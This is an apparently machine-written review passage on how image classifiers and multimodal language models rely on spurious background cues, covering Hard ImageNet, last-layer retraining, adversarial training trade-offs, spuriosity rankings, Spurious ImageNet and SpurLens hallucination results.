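An object's size and position can make a network rely more on the background, but they are a poor guide to which classes are affected most. Across ImageNet's classes, they were only weakly related to how well a network could name an object that was missing from the image.

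### Retraining the last layer

Moayeri and colleagues next tried to reduce this reliance by leaving the network's features unchanged and training only a new final layer, which decides how much weight each feature gets. They used two methods, Core Risk Minimization and deep feature reweighting. The second, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson had proposed earlier in 2022, retrains the final layer on equal numbers of images with and without the spurious features. If water is as common in pictures of other birds as in pictures of drakes, it no longer helps to identify a drake.

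To build the balanced set, they ranked the images in each class by how strongly they activated the spurious features, and took the top and bottom 100. The table gives part of their results. Accuracies are in per cent, and a lower accuracy with the object hidden is better:

| Network and method | Object visible | Object behind grey box | Relative foreground sensitivity | Heatmap overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
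| DeiT, ordinary final layer | 96.79 | 80.48 | −0.19 | 20.90 |
| DeiT, Core Risk Minimization | 96.39 | 78.74 | 0.02 | 21.57 |
| DeiT, balanced data | 96.66 | 77.01 | −0.20 | 21.63 |
| DeiT, both | 96.52 | 77.01 | −0.10 | 21.99 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary final layer | 94.25 | 69.39 | −0.18 | 18.44 |
| ResNet-50, Core Risk Minimization | 92.91 | 69.12 | −0.08 | 20.43 |
| ResNet-50, balanced data | 94.39 | 67.51 | −0.27 | 18.39 |
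| ResNet-50, both | 91.31 | 63.64 | −0.23 | 20.35 |

The ResNet-50 results do not support Moayeri and colleagues' statement that the two methods improve all their metrics. Balanced data lowered the model's relative foreground sensitivity from −0.18 to −0.27. Core Risk Minimization slightly raised its accuracy when grey pixels or a neighbouring part of the image covered the object, a test on which lower accuracy is better.

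The largest improvement came with ResNet-50, where using both methods lowered accuracy with the object hidden from 69.39% to 63.64%. Accuracy with the object visible also fell by about three points, so some of that improvement may have come from the classifier getting worse overall. The model still identified the hidden object in nearly two thirds of the pictures, while guessing among the 15 classes would be right about 7% of the time.

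Last-layer retraining also helped little in Fatima and colleagues' experiments. On the hardest images, with small objects on random backgrounds, it scored 59.79%, compared with 57.56% for ordinary fine-tuning. It trailed by about as much on the easiest images, and the overall averages were almost equal. Fine-tuning on equal numbers of images from every combination of size, position and background worked much better. It reached 54.45% for the smallest objects in the corner of random backgrounds, although the network had been trained on the same kind of artificial image.

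The method does much better on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, where the background matches the type of bird in 95% of training images. Wang and Lu (2026) report in *Inference Dynamics* that last-layer retraining raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 75.8% to 89.8%. But their measure of how much the background shifts the prediction fell only from 0.89 to 0.61, so the retrained networks were still sensitive to the background.

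Wang and Lu explain this by tracing the background's influence through the network. It starts in the part of each layer that corresponds to the background and then spreads. After roughly 60% of the layers, correcting that part no longer removes the influence, so changing the last layer comes too late. Retraining the last layer also can only reweight existing features, and a network may have few good ones for a ski or a hockey puck. This second limit probably matters more for Hard ImageNet.

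Removing the background before classification avoids both limits. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) used a segmentation model to isolate the object, and some classifiers then reached 100% on UrbanCars, a dataset of cars with misleading surroundings. But this depends on finding the object accurately, and Fatima and colleagues found automatic masks unreliable for small, thin objects such as insects.

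### Why adversarial training can increase reliance on the background

The RIVAL10 study found that adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity of all the groups it compared. This was the opposite of what other researchers' work implied. They had argued that adversarial examples work because networks rely on spurious correlations that an attacker can manipulate, in which case adversarial training should reduce that reliance. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) offered an explanation for the RIVAL10 result.

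They use a linear model in which the correct output depends only on core features:

$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{opt}\rangle + W$$

$X$ is a list of features with a Gaussian distribution, $W$ is random noise, and the ideal weights $\theta^{opt}$ are zero for every spurious feature. The spurious features are correlated with the core ones. An attacker may add a change $\delta$ to the features, as long as its size $\|\delta\|_p$ is at most $\epsilon$. For a model with weights $\theta$, the most damaging change raises the absolute error from $|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|$ to $|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle| + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Averaging the square of this error gives the adversarial loss:

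$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

The constants are $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $c_2 = 1-c_1^2$, and $\sigma_\theta$ is the model's typical error without an attack. That error is lowest at the ideal weights, but the attack adds the term $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, which can make other weights better overall.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature almost always have the same value. A model could put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or 0.5 on each, with nearly the same predictions. The effect of an attack depends on how the rules measure its size:

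- **ℓ2 (the square root of the summed squared changes):** an attack can shift the output by $\epsilon$ if the model uses only the core feature, and by $0.71\epsilon$ if it splits the weight.
- **ℓ1 (the sum of the changes):** the shift falls from $\epsilon$ to $0.5\epsilon$.
- **ℓ∞ (the largest change to any single feature):** the shift is $\epsilon$ in both cases, because the attacker can change both features by the full amount.

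Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the attacker has to divide a limited budget between the features, so a model is better protected if it also uses the spurious feature. But this lowers its accuracy when the spurious feature no longer matches the core one, because half of the prediction still depends on the spurious feature.

The ℓ∞ result changes if the spurious feature's values are larger. If they are three times as large, a weight of 1/6 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 did before. The attack can then shift the output by only $0.67\epsilon$, so using the spurious feature protects the model again.

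Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. Reliance on the spurious features grew with $\epsilon$ under ℓ1 and ℓ2, but under ℓ∞ only after they enlarged those features. An appendix to *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* describes the theory's limits. The most important is the assumption that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which fits a background better than it fits colour.

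### Tests on 20 networks

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-C and ObjectNet. The networks were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, each trained with ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks at one of five strengths. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as noise and blur to the whole ImageNet picture, so the object keeps its usual background. ObjectNet consists of photographs of household objects that people took in their homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

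Adversarially trained networks have lower ordinary accuracy, so Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on each new dataset by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was about the same for all networks on ImageNet-C, but it was lower for the adversarially trained ones on ObjectNet, as the theory predicts if they rely more on familiar backgrounds.

They write that ObjectNet changes only spurious features, but rotation and viewpoint also change how the object itself looks. ImageNet-9 isolates the background better by pasting objects onto backgrounds from the same class or from random classes. The more a model's accuracy drops from same-class to random backgrounds, the more it relies on the background. Relative to accuracy on same-class backgrounds, the drop was 9.7% for a standard ResNet-50 and 18.9% for the ResNet-50 with the strongest ℓ2 adversarial training.

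The evidence is strong for ℓ2 and mixed for ℓ∞. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger drop than the standard networks on ImageNet-9, and all ten did on Waterbirds. Of the ten ℓ∞ networks, five did on ImageNet-9 and six on Waterbirds. On Salient ImageNet-1M, relative core sensitivity fell as ℓ2 attacks grew stronger, but not with ℓ∞ attacks. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that this dataset's spurious features have a smaller scale because there are 1,000 classes to tell apart, but they did not test this. In some cases ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on the background, which the theory does not explain.

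Another experiment supports the idea that a spurious feature can protect a network. The researchers tinted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, mostly red for five classes and mostly green for the other five. Networks trained on images whose tint matched the class more reliably were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images were tinted the same way. This advantage was up to four times as large as without an attack.

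### What this means for Salient ImageNet

Salient ImageNet takes its features from a ResNet-50 with ℓ2 adversarial training, the type with the strongest evidence of increased reliance on spurious features. In Singla and colleagues' comparison of 42 models, a ResNet-50 trained the same way had a relative core sensitivity of 0.31, while the standard version had 0.46. The 630 spurious pairs among the 5,000 they labelled may therefore overstate how often a standard network's most important features are spurious. Salient ImageNet may also miss faint patterns that only standard networks use.

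This problem affects the noise tests less, because researchers can run them on any classifier. The large drop for drakes when noise covered the water came from a standard ResNet-50. The detector selected the 15 Hard ImageNet classes, but standard networks also recognised many pictures from those classes with the object removed.

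## December 2022 to 2026: tests on natural images and on multimodal language models

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) raised three objections to the group's own earlier noise tests. First, cameras do not produce photographs with one noisy region, so a network's errors on such images may not match its errors on an ordinary photograph of a drake on land. Better masks would not fix this. Second, the results changed with the strength of the noise and how it was measured. Third, networks differed in their tolerance of noise, partly because some of them, especially transformers, had trained on noisy images.

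They instead sorted ImageNet's unaltered photographs. Many pictures of otters show water, but some show an otter on land. If a network recognises otters in water more often than otters on land, it probably relies on the water.

### Spuriosity and the spurious gap

To sort the pictures automatically, Moayeri and colleagues used the spurious features that crowd workers had identified for Salient ImageNet-1M. The spuriosity of an image $x$ for class $c$ is

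$$\mathrm{spuriosity}(x,c) = \frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i\in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

Here $S(c)$ is the set of spurious features for class $c$, and $r_i(x)$ is the value of feature $i$ for image $x$. $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the class, which put all the features on the same scale. If a class has two spurious features and an image is two standard deviations above the mean on one and one standard deviation above it on the other, its spuriosity is 1.5.

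The spurious gap of a class is the difference between two accuracies:

$$\mathrm{gap}(c) = \mathrm{acc}(\text{10 highest-spuriosity images}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{10 lowest-spuriosity images})$$

Both groups come from the class's 50 validation images. A gap of 20 percentage points means the network classified two more of the ten otter images correctly when water was prominent.

The ranking also works for new tasks without new adversarial training. The researchers kept the features of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and fitted only a final layer to the new data, which takes minutes. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, they trained this layer to tell blond from brown hair and found features that responded to faces. The portraits with the highest and lowest values for these features differed in skin colour, so a classifier might associate brown skin with brown hair and fail on blond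 people with brown skin.

### What 89 models have in common

Moayeri and colleagues computed the gap for 89 models on the 357 classes with at least one known spurious feature. Every model was less accurate on the low-spuriosity images, by 10 to 30 points on average.

The variance of the gaps was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models. Classes with a large gap in one model also tended to have a large gap in others (the average correlation between pairs of models was 0.69). The researchers conclude that a model's training data influences this bias far more than its training method does.

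This comparison is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. All the models except CLIP were trained on ImageNet, so the study covers many methods but very little variation in data. Each class's gap also depends on only 20 photographs, which are the same for every model. If a few of them are hard for another reason, such as an otter half hidden behind a rock, that class's gap will shift in all 89 models. Such images would increase both the variance between classes and the correlation between models.

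Models that do well on high-spuriosity images generally also do well on low-spuriosity ones, so Moayeri and colleagues fitted a line that predicts low-spuriosity accuracy from high-spuriosity accuracy. They call a model's distance above the line its effective robustness. Zero-shot CLIP models were well above the line, but their advantage shrank considerably when a new final layer was trained on ImageNet, although the rest of the network had not changed.

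### Two disagreements between the measures

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest effective robustness of all the model types, and zero-shot CLIP had the highest. This is consistent with the group's finding earlier in 2022 that adversarial training can increase reliance on the background. The paper's introduction describes CLIP models as the most biased and adversarially trained models as the least, but the two names are probably in the wrong order, because the introduction also cites the earlier study as agreeing with it.

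The studies therefore agree about adversarial training, although they measured different things. The earlier one pasted objects onto new backgrounds and measured the drop in accuracy. The later one used effective robustness, which shows whether a model does worse without the usual cue than other models that are equally accurate when the cue is present. This measure may exaggerate the problem for adversarially trained networks, because one of them supplied the features used to rank the images, a flaw that the test with pasted objects does not have.

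The noise tests and the tests on natural images disagree about CLIP. In the noise tests on 42 models, CLIP transformers had the lowest relative core sensitivity, which suggested that they relied heavily on the surroundings. On natural images, zero-shot CLIP lost less accuracy than expected when the cue was missing, possibly because noise disrupts CLIP in ways that a missing cue does not. The natural-image result deserves more weight on this point because natural images are closer to the images models process in use.

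### Cues that lower accuracy

In 15.7% of the 357 classes, models did better when the spurious feature was weak or absent. The most extreme case was "car wheel", where average accuracy was 54.2 points lower on high-spuriosity images. The spurious feature was the body of the car, which is a core feature of several other ImageNet classes, so models tended to label images of whole cars as one of those classes.

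Moayeri and colleagues call this spurious feature collision. It could affect many classes, because 63.8% of the spurious features they found are core for some other class. However, the fault is sometimes in the labels, because ImageNet allows only one per picture and some of the "car wheel" photographs mostly show a car. The researchers suggest using negative gaps to find such labels, and in some cases cropping the picture to the object that the label names.

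### Retuning on low-spuriosity images

To reduce the gap, Moayeri and colleagues retuned the final layer of five models on the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity in each of the 357 classes. They stopped once the gap fell below 5%. The gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, and validation accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retuning on 100 random images per class did not have this effect.

The result looks much better than those from the group's attempts at last-layer retraining on Hard ImageNet, but the two tests measure different things. A network can close its spurious gap by recognizing otters on land more accurately or otters in water less accurately. It can also still label water with no otter in it as an otter, which the gap does not measure because it is computed only from images that contain the object.

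### Photographs of the cue alone

Neuhaus and colleagues tested for this second kind of failure. They call a spurious feature harmful only if it is enough to produce the class label when the object is absent. They argue that Salient ImageNet's noise tests did not establish whether its features were harmful. They also object to altering images at all, because noise and masks require accurate outlines, painting over an object leaves its shape visible, and a box that hides the shape also hides much of the scene.

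The Spurious ImageNet dataset has 75 real photographs for each of 100 classes. The pictures for "hummingbird", for example, include bird feeders without a hummingbird. All the photographs come from OpenImages, a collection of 9 million. Two people had to agree that each one showed the spurious feature but not the object, and at least two of four selected networks had to give it the class label. Because the photographs were chosen partly for causing these errors, the dataset can be used to compare networks but not to estimate how often they mislabel an average picture of a bird feeder.

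The score is again an AUC, here the probability that a network is more confident of "hummingbird" for a real hummingbird than for a picture of the cue alone. A network that ignored the cue should score close to 1. The table compares three network designs trained only on the usual ImageNet with the same designs trained first on ImageNet-21k, a larger version in which bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus have classes of their own:

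| Network | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k first |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.850 | 0.917 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 |

This is more direct evidence that training data matters than the comparison of 89 models, because here the data changed and the design did not. But the training method matters too. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.851, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 behind Salient ImageNet scored 0.651 after training on the same data. A different adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped select the photographs, which may have disadvantaged this type of network. Even without adversarial training, networks trained only on ImageNet ranged from 0.748 to 0.882. These differences are as large as those from adding data, so the evidence does not support the claim that data matters far more.

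Spurious ImageNet also shows that Salient ImageNet's five-feature limit left out many spurious features. Singla and colleagues had found none for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet.

### How SpurLens works

Feizi's group later removed the need for human labelling. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, applied the spurious gap to multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. Such a model can answer a question about any object, so the researchers needed cues for objects outside ImageNet too. Their method has four steps:

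1. GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that often appear with the target object. It then answers questions that filter out parts of the object, such as the screen of a laptop, and things that are hard to locate, such as sunlight.
2. OWLv2, a detector that can search for any object named in words, looks for each cue in every photograph. The photographs are then in order of its confidence that the cue is there.
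3. The multimodal model sees the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking. For each one it answers three versions of a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a fire hydrant in the image.
4. The researchers compute the gap for every cue and keep the cue with the largest gap.

They run this on photographs that contain the object and on photographs that do not. The share of "yes" answers is the model's perception accuracy on the first set and its hallucination rate on the second, where every "yes" is wrong.

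Ordinary accuracy can hide a large gap. If a share $\alpha$ of the photographs of an object lack the cue, overall accuracy is

$$\mathrm{PA} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{PA}_s + \alpha\,\mathrm{PA}_c$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_s$ is the accuracy with the cue and $\mathrm{PA}_c$ the accuracy without it. Suppose a model scores 88% with the cue and 68% without it, and only 5% of the photographs lack the cue. Its overall accuracy is 87%, just one point lower than if the cue were always there.

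### Recognition and hallucination in five models

Hosseini and colleagues tested four models with downloadable weights and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. A 2026 revision of the paper includes Qwen3.5, released that February. The photographs came from Hard ImageNet, the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 types of labelled object. The table gives perception accuracy in per cent, with the cue and without it:

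| Model | Hard ImageNet | ImageNet, 100 classes | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 99.3 / 93.4 | 98.4 / 91.7 | 95.3 / 80.1 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 98.0 / 88.2 | 97.0 / 83.3 | 96.9 / 86.4 |
| Llama-3.2 (11B) | 93.1 / 78.1 | 90.6 / 72.9 | 95.0 / 80.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 (7B) | 96.0 / 82.8 | 93.0 / 77.3 | 95.6 / 79.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 / 82.4 | 95.7 / 83.8 | 88.0 / 67.6 |

All five models were less accurate without the cue on all three datasets. GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop, 20.4 points on COCO. Qwen3.5 had a smaller drop than the older Qwen2-VL on COCO but a larger one on the other two datasets. The researchers warn against ranking the models by these figures, partly because the selected cue can differ from model to model.

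Hallucination rates, again in per cent, rose when the cue was present:

| Model | ImageNet, with / without cue | Ratio | COCO, with / without cue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 12.1 / 0.5 | 24.2 | 13.5 / 1.8 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 18.8 / 1.9 | 9.9 | 6.8 / 0.3 | 22.7 |
| Llama-3.2 | 9.0 / 0.5 | 18.0 | 18.1 / 3.8 | 4.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 18.4 / 1.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 / 2.7 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2 / 0.2 | 26.0 | 11.2 / 1.4 | 8.0 |

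Hosseini and colleagues write that the rate on ImageNet was at least 18 times higher with the cue than without it, but for Qwen3.5 it was about 10 times higher. The ratios are also imprecise when the rate without the cue is close to zero. GPT-4o-mini's rate without the cue, 0.2%, could have been rounded from anything between 0.15% and 0.25%, so its ratio could be between about 21 and 35.

LLaVA often reported a bird in images that showed only a feeder, much as the ImageNet classifiers had reported hummingbirds. Other cases may not be hallucinations. Mustard had the largest effect of any cue for "sandwich", raising Llama's hallucination rate by 67.7 points. But the test used other COCO pictures of food, so many of those with mustard probably showed hot dogs, which some people would call sandwiches.

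The effect also appeared without yes-or-no questions. When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL to describe COCO images in detail, it mentioned the absent object in 8.8% of the images with the cue and 1.4% of those without it.

### How much of the gap is chance

Keeping only the largest gap for each class makes the averages too high. Suppose a model recognises 90% of objects whether or not any cue is present. With 100 photographs at each end of the ranking, the gap for one cue would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The largest gap among 20 unrelated cues would then average about 8 points, even though none of the cues had any effect.

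Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that the gaps were statistically significant, but they did not include Qwen3.5 in this check. Overall, the cues are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a small average gap, such as Qwen2-VL's 5.9 points on Hard ImageNet, is weak evidence by itself. Chance is less of a concern for the hallucination results. At a true rate of 2%, the same calculation gives a gap of about 4 points, and the average gaps on COCO were between 6.5 and 19.2 points.

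Detector errors are a smaller concern. People agreed with the detector about 93% of the time on COCO and 89% on ImageNet. For 20 pairs of objects and cues, gaps based on human labels had a correlation of 0.988 with the automatic ones.

However, the images with and without a cue are different photographs, so the object itself may be smaller or less visible when the cue is missing. Waterbirds reduces this problem because its birds are pasted onto backgrounds. On that dataset, Qwen recognised 94.6% of waterbirds on water and 81.4% on land, and Llama recognised 94.3% and 79.9%. Hosseini and colleagues give these results little weight because the pictures are artificial, but the results do suggest that the background itself has an effect.

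### Prompts and the vision encoder

The researchers also tried to reduce the gap by changing the prompt. They took a majority vote over several wordings, asked for a description of the image first, warned the model about misleading backgrounds, or named the likely cues. In a final version, they named the strongest cue that SpurLens had found on the same images, which gave the model an unfair advantage.

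No prompt solved both problems. Asking for a description first lowered Qwen2-VL's hallucination rate on images with the cue from 9.5% to 4.0%, but its recognition gap grew from 6.2 to 12.9 points because it missed more objects when the cue was absent. With LLaVA, the warning about backgrounds raised recognition without the cue from 85.2% to 91.2%, but it also raised hallucination with the cue from 12.5% to 24.6%. These prompts seem mainly to have made the models more or less willing to answer "yes". Even naming the strongest cue did not remove the recognition gap.

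One reason may be that the problem starts before the language model. A multimodal model first passes the image through a vision encoder, which turns patches of it into lists of numbers. Hosseini and colleagues averaged these numbers over each Hard ImageNet picture and trained a simple classifier for each class on the averages. The classifiers had an average recognition gap of about 6 points, similar to Qwen2-VL's, so a gap can arise without a language model. This does not prove that the encoder is the source, because the classifiers could have learned the link between object and cue from their training pictures, in which the two usually appear together.

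In another experiment, the researchers deleted the patches containing the object before they reached the encoder. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 50.2% of Hard ImageNet pictures with the cue and 37.2% of those without it. Both rates are far higher than those on natural images, perhaps because pictures with missing patches are unfamiliar or because the gap has the object's shape. Qwen2-VL also reported objects in 6.6% of its answers about completely black images, so some hallucinations do not depend on visual cues.

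### Newer models

The five main models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. An appendix to the revised paper adds Hard ImageNet results for a model in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Its largest recognition gaps were 22.7 points for the gymnastic horizontal bar (10.7 for GPT-4o-mini), 15.3 for the space bar (42.0) and 2.0 for seat belts (2.0). The weakness evidently persisted in that generation, though these are again the largest of many gaps, on 50 photographs at each end.

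Other groups have found related failures. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) used image generators to make altered versions of scenes and found that mainstream multimodal models relied, to varying extents, on which objects usually appear together. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) planted spurious correlations in artificial text data and trained language models on it. The resulting false statements persisted in larger models, and methods that detect errors from a model's confidence or internal state often missed them.
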